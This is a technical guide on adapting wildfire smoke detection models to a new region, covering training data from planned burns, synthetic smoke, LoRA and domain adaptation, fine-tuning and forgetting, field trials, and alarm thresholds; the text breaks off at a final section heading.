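Planned burns are the most reliable way to film early smoke in a new region, because the crew knows where and when the fire will start. The Australian Capital Territory's parks and rural fire services managed the burns filmed for AusSmoke. The researchers set up handheld cameras before ignition and, for some burns, turned the Mount Stromlo camera towards the site in advance. The rest of the time, that camera rotated and recorded other smoke by chance.

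A single burn can fill several gaps in the training data. Cameras at 5, 15 and 30 km record the same plume at different sizes, and frames from just before ignition show the same hillside, light and weather without smoke. Pairing frames with and without smoke makes it hard for a detector to rely on the background instead of the smoke. The ignition time is also known, so the team can measure detection delay.

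Frames from one burn all show the same fire, so a dataset with many frames may cover few fires. In *Boreal Forest Fire*, Akhtar, Karjalainen and colleagues filmed four burns in Finland with a drone in high-resolution video and marked the smoke in individual frames by hand. The dataset also has labelled video clips and smoke outlines, and Pölönen and Honkavaara report successfully training wildfire detection models on it. Because it covers only four fires, a team that kept one for testing would have three left for training.

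A training set built from planned burns may have no low, wind-blown plumes, because crews avoid burning on hot, windy days. Crews also often light a fire along a line, which can make more smoke in the first few minutes than a fire started by lightning or a spark from a machine. To cover wind-blown plumes and fires that start with less smoke, the team will need wildfire images, perhaps from local fire agencies' archives. Li and colleagues added images from Australia's fire managers and detection cameras for AusSmoke.

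### Synthetic smoke

A team with no images of local fires can paste smoke onto images of the local landscape. Gaba (2025), in *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection*, took pictures of smoke on white backgrounds and blended them into smoke-free frames from California's cameras. He varied the smoke's size, shape, direction, colour and transparency. Because the position of the added smoke is already known, nobody has to outline it by hand.

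He then tested three networks on real smoke images that he had outlined by hand. Two of them, trained on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, had average IoUs of 0.07 and 0.04. The third, a U-Net trained on synthetic images and then on four-fifths of the labelled real images, reached 0.19 on the remaining fifth. All three scores are too low for practical use.

The experiment can't show what synthetic smoke adds to real smoke, because Gaba did not train a network on the real images alone. If that network had scored 0.10, the synthetic images would have helped; if it had scored 0.30, they would have done harm. An older comparison, described by Li and colleagues, also lacked a model trained only on real images. Models trained on Smoke5K, which has about 1,000 real and 4,000 synthetic images, did better than models trained on more than 70,000 synthetic images. The real images therefore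 helped, but it is unclear whether the 4,000 synthetic ones did.

Gaba suspects that his pasted smoke stood out too sharply. To look real, a pasted plume has to let through the right share of the background's light at each pixel. He set the blend using the brightness of the two pictures, but brightness is only a rough guide to that share. A network trained on these images can learn to look for hard edges that real plumes don't have.

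Gaba tried to make the pictures more realistic with networks that generate or restyle images, but none of the results were good enough. One method left sharp edges round the smoke, another carried over parts of the background and produced haze, and a third blurred the images and altered their colours. Image matting looked more promising. It estimates how much of each pixel's light comes from the smoke, so the plume can be cut out of a real photograph and placed on a new background. But a person has to mark which areas are definitely smoke, definitely background or uncertain. Gaba could not make enough of these images to train a detector, so their value for training is untested.

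Good synthetic images could still show smoke over eucalypts before the first local fire, with plumes of whatever sizes the training set lacks. This would address the risk that a detector associates eucalypts with clear air. But synthetic images can't show how smoke from local vegetation rises and spreads, and they don't add local examples of things that look like smoke. A team that uses them should train one detector with them and one without, then compare the two on real fires only.

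### An order of collection for a limited budget

1. **Use public images from several countries.** They cost little beyond the time to check them. Choose datasets with camera views and plume sizes like those expected in the target region, and remove duplicates. Keep only a few frames per fire. If the team can afford to label 1,200 frames, seven per fire will cover about 170 fires, while 40 per fire will cover 30.
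2. **Record smoke-free images from the new cameras.** Start before the fire season and include the weather and farm work that could cause false alarms. Label the detector's false alarms before anything else.
3. **Film planned burns from several distances.** Start recording before ignition. Reserve some burns for testing before looking at any results, and spread the rest across the main vegetation types.
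4. **Ask local agencies for wildfire images.** Give priority to hot, windy days and to fires that began differently from planned burns.
5. **Try synthetic smoke for the gaps that remain.** Keep it only if it improves results on real local fires that the team has set aside for tuning.
6. **Label more frames from fires already in the training set.** This is usually the least useful purchase, except where the detector keeps missing the first faint smoke.

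## Adapting the model to the new region

If a source-trained model does badly in the target region, a team can change the model as well as its training data. The options depend mainly on whether the team has images from the region and how many are labelled. The team near Canberra might have no local images before its cameras go up, thousands of unlabelled frames within a week, and labelled smoke from a few planned burns some months later.

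### No images from the target region

A team without local images can use the source-trained model unchanged, but it can't tell in advance whether the model will work well. The US-trained model of Knezevic and colleagues mapped European fires well, with an F1 of 0.881 for fires in 2024 and 0.883 for those in 2025. The Nemo smoke detector, also used unchanged, performed badly on Fuego's small plumes.

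A team can still choose how to train the model on source images. The special training methods in *WILDS* did little to help or made results worse on camera-trap images. Another approach starts with a large pretrained network and limits how much of it the training can change. These networks have an encoder, which turns an image into features (internal numbers that describe it), and a decoder, which turns the features into a map. Full fine-tuning changes both parts, while decoder-only fine-tuning keeps the encoder fixed.

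Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also freezes the encoder's original weights but adds small trainable corrections to some of its layers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA replaces W with

W' = W + BA

If the layer has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A condenses the input into r numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the output. These are the counts for a layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and r = 8:

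| Matrix | Size | Numbers in it | Changes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 768 × 768 | 589,824 | No |
| A | 8 × 768 | 6,144 | Yes |
| B | 768 × 8 | 6,144 | Yes |

Training therefore adjusts 12,288 numbers, about 2.1 per cent as many as W contains. Because the correction passes through only eight numbers, it can't overwrite everything the layer learned in pretraining. This may reduce overfitting to the source region, but the correction could be too small for a task that needs very different features.

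*Low-Rank Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models for Wildfire Mapping Using Sentinel-2 Data* (May 2026) compared the three methods on burned-area mapping in the United States and Canada. It used the split described earlier, with 1,522 test fires in boreal forest and tundra and 2,298 training fires from other biomes. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Pretrained network | Full fine-tuning | Decoder only | LoRA |
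|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| DINOv3 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Prithvi-v2 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 88.1 |

Full fine-tuning performed worst on all three networks. The researchers suggest this was probably because changing every weight led to overfitting. They attribute Prithvi-v2's larger gain from LoRA partly to its pretraining on satellite images, but they also added LoRA to more of its layers. This gave its encoder 3.1 million trainable parameters, compared with 0.44 million for each of the others, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the pretraining from that of the additional LoRA layers.

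Fine-tuning with LoRA also trains a larger share of the parameters here than the paper's figure of "less than 1%" suggests. The share is 1.03 per cent for Prithvi-v2's encoder, but 6.8 per cent for the whole network because the decoder is trained in full. For the other two networks, the whole-network share is about 15 per cent.

No model trained on labels from the boreal and tundra fires, so the study tested training methods on an unseen region, not adaptation with local data. The training and test fires may also come from different years, so the scores can't separate the effect of the year from that of the biome. Without a score from a comparable model trained on boreal and tundra fires, the study ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much performance is lost in the new region. An F1 of 88.1 could be close to the best possible result on these fires or well below it.

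### Aligning features with unlabelled images

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images. One common form, feature alignment, tries to remove differences between the regions from the features that the detector uses. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel feature cooperative alignment and fusion for unsupervised domain adaptation smoke detection*, used these steps:

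1. Train a smoke detector on the labelled source images.
2. Train small extra networks, called domain classifiers, to tell from the features whether an image came from the source or the target.
3. Hold the domain classifiers fixed and adjust the part of the detector that produces the features, so that the classifiers give the wrong answer. Keep training the detector on the source labels at the same time.
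4. Alternate between the second and third steps. If the classifiers can do no better than guess, they can no longer find a difference between the two sets of features.

In two of their experiments, the researchers used artificial pictures of smoke over forests as source images and real photographs as target images. They also tried a change to the network that combines features at several scales to help detect small plumes. The table gives average precision in per cent on the real photographs.

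| Method | Source: real smoke pasted onto forests | Source: simulated smoke pasted onto forests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv5 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| With feature alignment | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| With the network change | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| With both | 21.6 | 14.3 |

Alignment helped in both cases, but changing the network helped slightly more and needs no target images. Even the best scores are too low for use in a working camera.

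Alignment for smoke detection goes back at least to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation from Synthesis to Reality in Single-model Detector*. They found that domain classifiers worked better than directly penalising statistical differences between the two sets of features, as CORAL does.

The two unsupervised networks that Gaba tried, with IoUs of 0.07 and 0.04, used related methods. One aligned the predicted smoke outlines instead of the internal features. The other trained the network to be as confident on real images as on synthetic ones, but a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate. All these experiments moved from artificial smoke to real smoke. None tested the gap between real Californian and real Australian images, which may be easier to close.

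### Translating images and generating labels

Image translation changes the pictures instead of the features. With CycleGAN, a method that doesn't need matching pictures of the same place, the Canberra team would:

1. Collect labelled Californian images and unlabelled Australian ones.
2. Train one network to make Californian images look Australian and another to do the reverse.
3. Train two more networks to tell translated images from real ones, and adjust the translators until their images pass as real.
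4. Penalise the translators when an image translated to the other style and back differs from the original.
5. Translate the Californian images, keep their smoke labels and train the detector on the result.

Image translation could produce pictures of smoke over eucalypts before the first local fire, and a person can check these pictures for mistakes much more easily than a model's features. But the labels remain correct only if the translation leaves the smoke where it was. If the Australian images contain almost no smoke, the translation model may learn to remove faint plumes because pictures without them look more like the Australian ones. It may also add haze to an image labelled as smoke-free.

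CycleGAN blurred Gaba's images and altered their colours. Zhou and colleagues argue against image translation for smoke detection because the detector then depends heavily on the quality of the generated images.

In a third method, self-training, the source-trained model labels target images and is then trained on the labels it gave with high confidence, called pseudo-labels. If the model labels fog as smoke with high confidence, training on those labels reinforces the error.

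Pseudo-labels can't show whether the model has improved. In *Calibrated Weak Supervision for Post-Harvest Burned-Cropland Mapping Under Label Scarcity* (2026), stricter labelling rules led to better scores on held-out labels made by the same rules. The researchers warn that these scores show agreement with the rules, not better burned-area maps.

### When alignment matches the wrong things

Alignment can do harm when fire is rarer in the target images than in the source images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, describe the problem for damaged and undamaged buildings. The same reasoning applies to images with and without smoke:

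P_source(x) = π_source · P_source(x | smoke) + (1 − π_source) · P_source(x | clear)

P_target(x) = π_target · P_target(x | smoke) + (1 − π_target) · P_target(x | clear)

Here π is the share of images with smoke. Feature alignment makes the overall feature distributions of the two regions similar, but it can still match smoke images from one region with clear images from the other.

Suppose half the Californian training images show smoke, but only 2 per cent of the Australian images do. Suppose also that alignment succeeds completely, so that both sets have the same distribution of features, and that the detector makes no errors on the Californian images. It then labels half the images in each set as smoke. Out of 1,000 Australian images, it raises 500 alarms, although only 20 show smoke. Even if it finds all 20, the other 480 alarms are false, a false alarm rate of 49 per cent among the 980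 images without smoke.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general version of this result. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that when the two regions have different class shares, better alignment raises the lower limit on their combined error. Alignment is rarely complete in practice, so the harm is usually smaller than in the example.

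Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that alignment can match the wrong classes but say this can't happen in their work, because smoke is their only category. That seems mistaken, since their detector still has to separate smoke from everything else in the image.

A team can reduce the problem by using source images with about the same share of smoke as the target images. Fire records could provide a rough estimate of the target share. But alignment can still go wrong when the shares are equal, for example by matching Australian fog with Californian smoke. According to *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021), a method that aligns the features well and makes few errors on source images may succeed or fail on target images.

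It is also hard to know when to stop training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes experiments on images of digits in which target accuracy rose quickly and then fell as training continued. Accuracy fell further when the proportions of each digit differed more between the source and target images. A team would need some labelled target images to notice the fall.

Wang and colleagues offer a compromise in which people label only some positive examples. Their method trains a model on past disasters, then adapts it with a few labelled damaged buildings and many unlabelled buildings. For each of two areas burned in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, they used 50 labelled damaged buildings and 2,000 unlabelled buildings. They report that the method generally outperformed the alternatives on a set of disasters from around the world. A smoke-detection team could try something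 similar with a few confirmed plumes and its unlabelled footage, but the study tested only building damage.

### What a few hundred local labels can do

A few local labels can help a model more than a large amount of data from elsewhere, as the eight labelled blocks in the Greek and Spanish fire study showed. An early smoke detection experiment also supports this. For *Combining YOLO V5 and Transfer Learning for Smoke-Based Wildfire Detection* (2023), Raita-Hakola, Rahkonen and colleagues used drones to film four planned burns in Finnish boreal forest. They kept one burn for testing and trained detectors on images from the other three. They trained another detector on 590 wildfire images, mostly from desert-like places. All the detectors started from a YOLOv5 network pretrained on everyday objects, with its first ten layers frozen.

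| Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 mostly desert-like | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 390 boreal | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 700 boreal | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1,010 boreal | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 1,320 boreal | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 1,630 boreal | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The desert-trained detector failed in Finland despite a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.88 on images from its own dataset. Its transfer loss was 0.66 relative to the 700-image boreal detector. The researchers suggest that the desert-trained detector had learned the surroundings visible beside and through the smoke, but they didn't test this. The drones' viewpoint may also have contributed to the loss.

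F1 stopped improving after 700 images, which is unsurprising because every training image came from the same three burns. The test set had only 101 images, all from one burn, so scores on another Finnish fire could be quite different.

The images were quick to label. The researchers estimate that one person can draw a single box round the whole plume in about 50 images an hour, or 390 images in about eight hours. They also tried drawing several small boxes that contained only smoke, but this took longer and worked badly, with recall no higher than 0.11.

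This experiment shows the value of local labels, but not how much starting from an existing smoke detector would add, because the boreal detectors were not trained from the desert one.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of old skills

Fine-tuning a smoke detector means continuing its training on labelled images from the new region. It needs fewer local images than training from scratch because the detector has already learned useful features. Hamdan and colleagues tested fine-tuning in their 2026 study of Malaysian peat fires. They first trained networks on the GWFP wildfire dataset, which has about 27,500 images with smoke and 27,500 without. They then fine-tuned the networks on peat videos, using seven of the ten for training and three for validation, and repeated this five times with different splits. Each training set had about 2,700 image patches with fire and 2,700 without.

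| Network | Accuracy on peat, no wildfire training | Accuracy on peat, wildfire training first |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 71.2% | 88.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 72.2% | 91.1% |
| ResNet50 | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| The researchers' modified ResNet50 | 77.2% | 91.6% |

Networks trained on wildfires first were 14 to 19 percentage points more accurate. The modified network's F1 rose from 77.1 to 91.5 per cent. The exact scores may be too high, because the researchers used the validation patches both to choose the best version of each network and to score it.

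They then compared three ways of training the modified network and tested each on both kinds of fire.

| Training | Accuracy on wildfires | Accuracy on peat fires |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfires only | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Wildfires, then peat only | 69.0% | 91.6% |
| Wildfires, then a mixture of both | 89.7% | 90.1% |

Fine-tuning on peat alone lowered the wildfire score by 26.2 points. Mixed training lowered it by only 5.5 points and scored 1.5 points lower on peat than fine-tuning on peat alone. The paper gives the same peat score, 77.2 per cent, for the fine-tuned network in the first row and the network trained on peat without any wildfire images, which may be a coincidence or an error. The gain on peat from fine-tuning the wildfire detector is therefore less certain than the loss on wildfires.

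The loss, often called catastrophic forgetting, happens because fine-tuning on new images reduces only the error on those images. If w stands for the network's weights and E_new for its average error on the new images, training looks for weights that make E_new(w) small. Some of those weights also help to recognise old fires. Nothing penalises changing them, even if the change makes the detector miss flames or tall smoke columns. Mixed training puts both errors into the quantity it reduces:

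E(w) = λ · E_old(w) + (1 − λ) · E_new(w)

The value of λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old images count. A change that makes the model slightly better on peat but much worse on wildfires now raises the total error.

If a team combined all 55,000 GWFP images with 5,400 peat patches and drew training batches of 256 at random, each batch would contain only about 23 peat patches. The old data could dominate training, as the outside pixels probably did in the study by Stark and colleagues. Drawing half of each batch from each dataset avoids this, but it repeats each peat patch about ten times as often as each wildfire image, which may cause overfitting. A team can try several proportions of old and new data and compare the results on local fires set aside for tuning.

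A detector's accuracy on images from its source region can matter even to a team that will never use it there, because those images may include fires that are rare in the local training data but still possible in the target region. For example, a Malaysian agency may face flaming fires as well as peat fires, and a team that fine-tunes on mild planned burns still needs to detect wind-driven wildfires.

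LoRA is another way to preserve the model's earlier abilities, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. A team can store one large network and load a different set of added weights for each region. *Low-Rank Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models for Wildfire Mapping Using Sentinel-2 Data* proposes this for places such as Africa and Australia but does not test it. That study also trained the decoder on the source images. If a team trains the decoder on local images, it has to store a separate decoder for each region too.

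Fine-tuning can also improve one output and worsen another. *Accelerating Wildfire Hazard Mapping Across Canada with an AI Surrogate Modelling Framework* (2026) describes a model that predicts the results of fire simulations. Regional fine-tuning cut the model's burn probability error by more than 90 per cent, but in one test scenario it made the fire intensity predictions worse on every measure. Similarly, a smoke detector could get better at detecting nearby plumes and worse at detecting distant ones, with little change in its average score.

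### Many local labels

With labels from many separate fires, a team can train a local model and measure the target reference score. The model should still start from a pretrained network, and adding images from outside the region may help. In the PyroNear tests, adding the other five datasets improved the detector's results on every test set.

Having "many" local labels means having labels from many different fires and conditions, not just many frames, so the 1,630 Finnish training images are closer to a few labels than to many. Even a large local dataset can cover only one season or one type of vegetation, and a model trained on it alone may fail elsewhere in the same region. The team can test a purely local model, a fine-tuned one and a mixed one on the same held-out local fires. If all three perform about equally well, the mixed model is usually the safer choice because it was trained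 on more kinds of fire.

### Choosing a method

| Available from the target region | What to try first | In its favour | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images | The source-trained model as it is; for large pretrained networks, LoRA on source images | Needs no local data | Nobody can tell how well it works there |
| Unlabelled images | Label a few hundred; try alignment or translation only as an experiment | Images are cheap to collect | Smoke matches fog; false alarms rise when smoke is rarer; translation alters the smoke |
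| A few confirmed plumes and many unlabelled images | Mixed fine-tuning, after checking some of the images for smoke-free examples | Uses rare local fires | Missed plumes enter the training data as smoke-free |
| Labels from a few fires | Mixed fine-tuning with some layers frozen, or LoRA | Large gains from little labelling | Overfitting to those fires; loss of old skills |
| Labels from many fires | Compare local, fine-tuned and mixed models | Provides a target reference score | Labels may cover only one season or kind of fire |

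### Minimum check after adaptation

1. **Keep the original model.** Score it alongside the adapted one, on the same images. Set each model's alarm threshold on separate tuning images.
2. **Test on local fires that played no part in training or tuning.** Compare recall for each fire, and separately for small and distant plumes.
3. **Test on local smoke-free images.** Include fog, dust and low sun. The adapted peat detector raised false alarms on an average of 3.7 per cent of frames in five smoke-free videos. At one picture a minute, that would be about 53 false alarms a day.
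4. **Repeat the old source-region test.** A large drop may mean that the model has lost skills it will need for rare fires in the target region.
5. **Count the fires on which the two models differ.** Suppose the adapted model finds three fires that the original missed, but misses one that the original found. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 62.5 per cent of the time, so the team would need more fires before concluding that adaptation had helped.

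## Running a trial and watching the model in use

A detector that did well on stored images still has to work with rain on the lens, through a week of fog and with reviewers who have other duties. Before relying on it, a fire agency can run it on local cameras while lookouts, patrols and the public keep finding fires as usual. Engineers often call this a shadow trial. The alarms go to a log and a few reviewers, and dispatchers don't act on them.

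To find the fires that the detector missed, the team needs a list that other people compiled without using the detector. Once dispatchers act on the alarms, some fires enter the official record only because the detector found them, so recall calculated from that record will be too high. A reviewer who sees an unreported fire should call it in. The team can then leave that fire out of the recall calculation unless a separate report also arrives.

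### An Australian trial from 2010

*Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The trial's design is still useful, although its cameras are long out of date. The researchers lit 12 small fires to compare camera systems with a trained observer on a fire tower near Tumut, New South Wales. Two of the systems detected smoke automatically, and their operators checked the alerts before reporting them.

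| Fires | Seen by tower observer | Reported by FireWatch | Reported by Forest Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 forest fires | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 stationary fires, 2 of them at night | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Neither the observer nor the camera companies knew where or when these fires would start. Afterwards, the researchers gave the companies the maps and ignition times so they could correct wrongly matched reports and point out burns hidden behind poles or other cameras. The companies could not add new reports.

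The trial started late and ran from March to May, after good rain, with only one unplanned bushfire across the two study areas. The researchers had hoped to compare three fuel types at three distances and three levels of fire danger, but the late start and the weather ruled out most of those comparisons. The cameras did better on the larger burns that land agencies lit. False alarms were not a problem, but the autumn was mild and operators checked every alert, so the trial gives little evidence of how the system would perform in a dusty January.

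### How long to run it, and where

A trial near Canberra should last about a year. Matthews and colleagues put the fire season in southern Australia at roughly October to March. If the trial starts in winter, the team can tune the model on fog and low sun before summer brings dry grass, harvest dust and wildfires. Autumn then brings planned burns. If the fire season is quiet, the team should extend the trial instead of drawing conclusions from a few fires.

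The organisers of a 2022 trial in Alberta, Canada, left time for calibration before the test, which they scheduled for July to September, according to FPInnovations' *The faster (the response) the better*. All six camera systems stood on the same lookout tower near Slave Lake, which makes comparing them fairer but limits the trial to one landscape.

South Australia is trialling AI fire-detection cameras in more varied country. It has used eight cameras in the plantations of the Limestone Coast since 2023. The new site at Mount Crawford has native vegetation, farms and homes as well as plantations (Glam Adelaide, *AI powered camera to help detect bushfires earlier in Adelaide Hills*). The state government has already switched the system on for the 2026–27 season (PIRSA, *AI-powered bushfire detection system switched on ahead of fire danger season*).

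The model version and settings should stay fixed during the scored part of a trial. Some operators, such as those in Tasmania, continually train their systems, according to The Star's *Smoke alert! Early detection cameras can prevent deadly bushfires in Australia* (2026). If an update can't wait, the team can run the old and new versions side by side and score them separately.

### Finding the fires that the detector missed

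Planned burns are the easiest fires to score because their ignition times are known. The reviewers shouldn't see the burn schedule, and the team should report results for planned burns separately from those for wildfires.

For other fires, the team can combine emergency calls, tower logs, aircraft reports, satellite hot spots and burning permits. The best source varies by place. Lookouts find about 30 per cent of Alberta's fires each year, according to the Government of Alberta's *How we fight wildfires*. In New South Wales, lookouts accounted for less than 1 per cent of the fires reported to the Rural Fire Service between 2004 and 2009, while the public and agency staff reported over 95 per cent. Where few people live, a fire may not appear in any of these records.

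For each recorded fire, the team checks whether a camera was running and had a clear view, then looks for an alarm at the right place and time. If a ridge hid the fire, the team needs another camera rather than a better model. Coverage estimates don't always separate these blocked views from fires the model missed. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* assumes that cameras detect every fire within a given radius, so its coverage figures for California are upper limits on what the cameras detect.

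Two lists of fires compiled separately can also be used to estimate roughly how many fires are missing from both. Suppose the detector found 40 fires and the other records contain 50, with 32 on both lists. The detector's recall on the recorded fires is 32/50, or 0.64. If its recall was the same on unrecorded fires, there were about 40/0.64, or 62.5, fires in all. The lists contain 58 different fires, so four or five are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because large fires are easier for both people and cameras to find, so the lists overlap more than independent ones would.

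In recent announcements, agencies mostly count successes. California's camera network flagged about 3,600 fires in 12 months, more than half of them before any 911 call, according to state fire agency figures in Security Today (2026). The eight Limestone Coast cameras have detected 87 unplanned fires, according to the Premier of South Australia (2026). These figures are good evidence that cameras find real fires, often early. Calculating recall and precision would also require the number of fires that burned in view without an alarm and the number of false alarms, respectively.

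### What a perfect record over 30 fires can prove

Suppose the detector finds all 30 fires in a trial. If its true miss rate is m and the fires are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − m)³⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

At 95 per cent confidence, the detector could still miss almost one fire in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of fires gives a quick approximation of this upper limit on the miss rate.

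| Fires, none missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one miss in 30 fires, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 15 per cent. The formula assumes that the fires are independent, so 30 burns that one crew lit over three mild days provide less evidence than 30 fires spread over a year.

### How many alarms people would have to check

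For their 2024 dataset, Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024), in *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, collected images from a network of about 130 cameras in the western United States. At one image a minute, the network produces:

130 × 1,440 = 187,200 images a day

Some years ago, Fernandes and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of 1.13 per cent on Portuguese images. At that rate, a detector on this network would raise about 2,115 false alarms a day, or one every 41 seconds, if none of the images showed smoke. Checking each for 30 seconds would take almost 18 hours. In The Journal's *States across the wildfire-prone Western U.S. are using AI for early detection*, Patrick Roberts of the research organisation RAND points out that false alarms take up time and attention.

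The actual workload would be smaller, because Lostanlen and colleagues discard night images and a reviewer can treat a run of alarms from one camera as a single event. If half the images are taken at night and each run averages ten alarms, 2,115 alarms a day become about 106 events.

The Portuguese detector also found 80.4 per cent of the smoke. Applying both rates to the 130 cameras shows how precision falls as smoke becomes rarer.

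| Share of images with smoke | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the Portuguese dataset | 60,204 | 1,269 | 98% |
| 1% | 1,505 | 2,094 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 151 | 2,113 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 15 | 2,115 | 0.7% |

The low precision that Govil and colleagues found on live cameras remained even after they merged repeats within an hour. As Dewangan and colleagues note, Govil's team did not report how many fires the system missed, so its recall in the field is unknown.

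### Setting the alarm threshold on local images

The same confidence score can mean different things in different places. In PyroNear's 2024 experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 depending on the dataset, although every detector was the same type of network. Even a threshold chosen on the right dataset may not suit a working camera. PyroNear chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1, and 2,934 of the 3,292 images in its own dataset showed smoke. The threshold with the highest F1 would probably be higher on a camera that rarely records smoke.

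A team can start from the number of alarms its reviewers can handle. In an invented example, ten cameras near Canberra have recorded several weeks of smoke-free images and ten fires that the team has set aside for tuning.

| Threshold | False alarms a day, repeats merged | Tuning fires found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 140 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 6 of 10 |

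If the reviewers can check 20 alarms a day, 0.20 is the obvious choice.

The threshold can also vary with the time of day. Govil and colleagues set theirs using the average score at the same hour over the previous three days, so that regular morning fog or glare would set off fewer alarms. One risk is that smoke from a fire that has smouldered for days would also raise the threshold.

Sandireddy instead starts from the share of fire and smoke images that the agency is willing to miss, α. His method, split conformal calibration, has four steps:

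1. Run the detector on n images that show fire or smoke and were not in its training data.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold.

With 99 images and a 5 per cent target, k is 5. If a new smoke image comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places when ranked among the 99 existing scores. Five of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 per cent.

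Sandireddy tested this on two detectors by splitting the D-Fire test images in half 200 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3 per cent of fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4 per cent. Calibrating for a 5 per cent miss rate gave thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42, and the average miss rate stayed just within the target. The false alarm rate was 1.2 to 3.0 per cent, depending on the detector and on how it combined detections into one score. With a 1 per cent target, the false alarm rate rose to between 6.7 and 21.9 per cent. D-Fire's smoke-free images include many look-alikes, so everyday footage might produce fewer false alarms.

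### Which guarantees fail in a new region

The 5 per cent limit depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping new images with calibration images wouldn't change the probabilities. Images of smoke over Californian chaparral and Australian eucalypts don't meet that condition. If thin smoke scores lower near Canberra, a model using a threshold set on Californian images can miss far more than 5 per cent of it. The false alarm rate may also change, because the method doesn't guarantee one.

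Even within the same region, the guarantee covers only the average over all images with fire or smoke. At the 5 per cent target, Sandireddy's two detectors missed 8.2 and 8.6 per cent of the images that showed smoke without flames. A network that watches for distant smoke would therefore have a miss rate above the target, even if the detectors did as well on each type of image as they did for Sandireddy.

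Calibrating on local images restores the guarantee only for conditions similar to those in the images. Because frames of one fire aren't independent, the team can give each fire one score, such as its highest frame score in the first ten minutes of visible smoke. The team then needs at least 19 fires for a 5 per cent target and at least 99 for a 1 per cent target. With fewer, k is 0 and the rule raises an alarm on every image.

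### Waiting for confirmation

A system can reduce false alarms by waiting until a detection appears in two images in a row, but fog that causes a false alarm at 7:00 will often still be there at 7:01. With a false alarm rate of 1.13 per cent on 130 cameras, about 1,480 false alarms a day would pass the check if 70 per cent recurred in the next image. If false alarms were independent, the rate would fall to 0.0113², or 0.013 per cent, which is about 24 a day.

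Waiting for two detections in a row before raising an alarm also delays real alarms. If a detector finds thin smoke in half of the images, independently from one image to the next, it needs two images on average for one detection and six for two in a row. At one image a minute, the second detection adds an average of four minutes.

A second detector can confirm alerts instead. Nagaraja, Zhao and Bartos, in *Scalable Automated Video Labeling for Early Wildfire Smoke Detection*, propose a fast detector that raises the first alert and a more cautious one that confirms it. They ran each detector separately on 144 fire sequences from Southern California, filmed between 2023 and 2025 and excluded from training.

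| | First detector | Confirming detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences with smoke correctly found | 111 | 110 |
| Sequences with a false detection | 10 | 4 |
| Sequences with no detection | 23 | 30 |
| Average delay | 7.0 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

The paper's abstract reports no false positives in these sequences, which contradicts the paper's own counts. Another table gives 6 false detections and 27 sequences without a detection for the first detector. The 144 sequences amount to about eight days of footage from one camera. Four false detections in eight days would mean about 65 a day across 130 cameras, although footage from around known fires may not be typical.

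The researchers did not score the two stages as one system. If an alert required both stages to detect the smoke, the system would find between 77 and 114 of the 144 fire sequences, depending on how much their misses overlap and what happened in the sequences with false detections. The alert would also wait for the slower detector. The paper lists 14 of the confirming detector's misses as occurring at night and 7 in clear daylight.

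This test covers new years but not a new region, because the training images included earlier fires from the same camera network. Another comparison in the paper is closer to moving a model to a new region. Versions of the detectors trained only on Brazilian and French datasets produced false detections in 37 and 18 of the Californian sequences. Adding Californian images to the training data reduced these to 10 and 4, but the number of sequences with no detection rose from 13 to 23 and from 22 to 30. Some of that rise may come from changed confidence scores.

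General-purpose models are not yet an obvious substitute for the second detector. In *AI4Fire*, six of them, including GPT-6 Astra, recognised 55 to 74 per cent of smoke frames, even with an earlier frame for comparison. Images that have already triggered an alarm may be easier, but a team should measure how many real fires a general-purpose model would reject when used as a filter.

### Monitoring after launch

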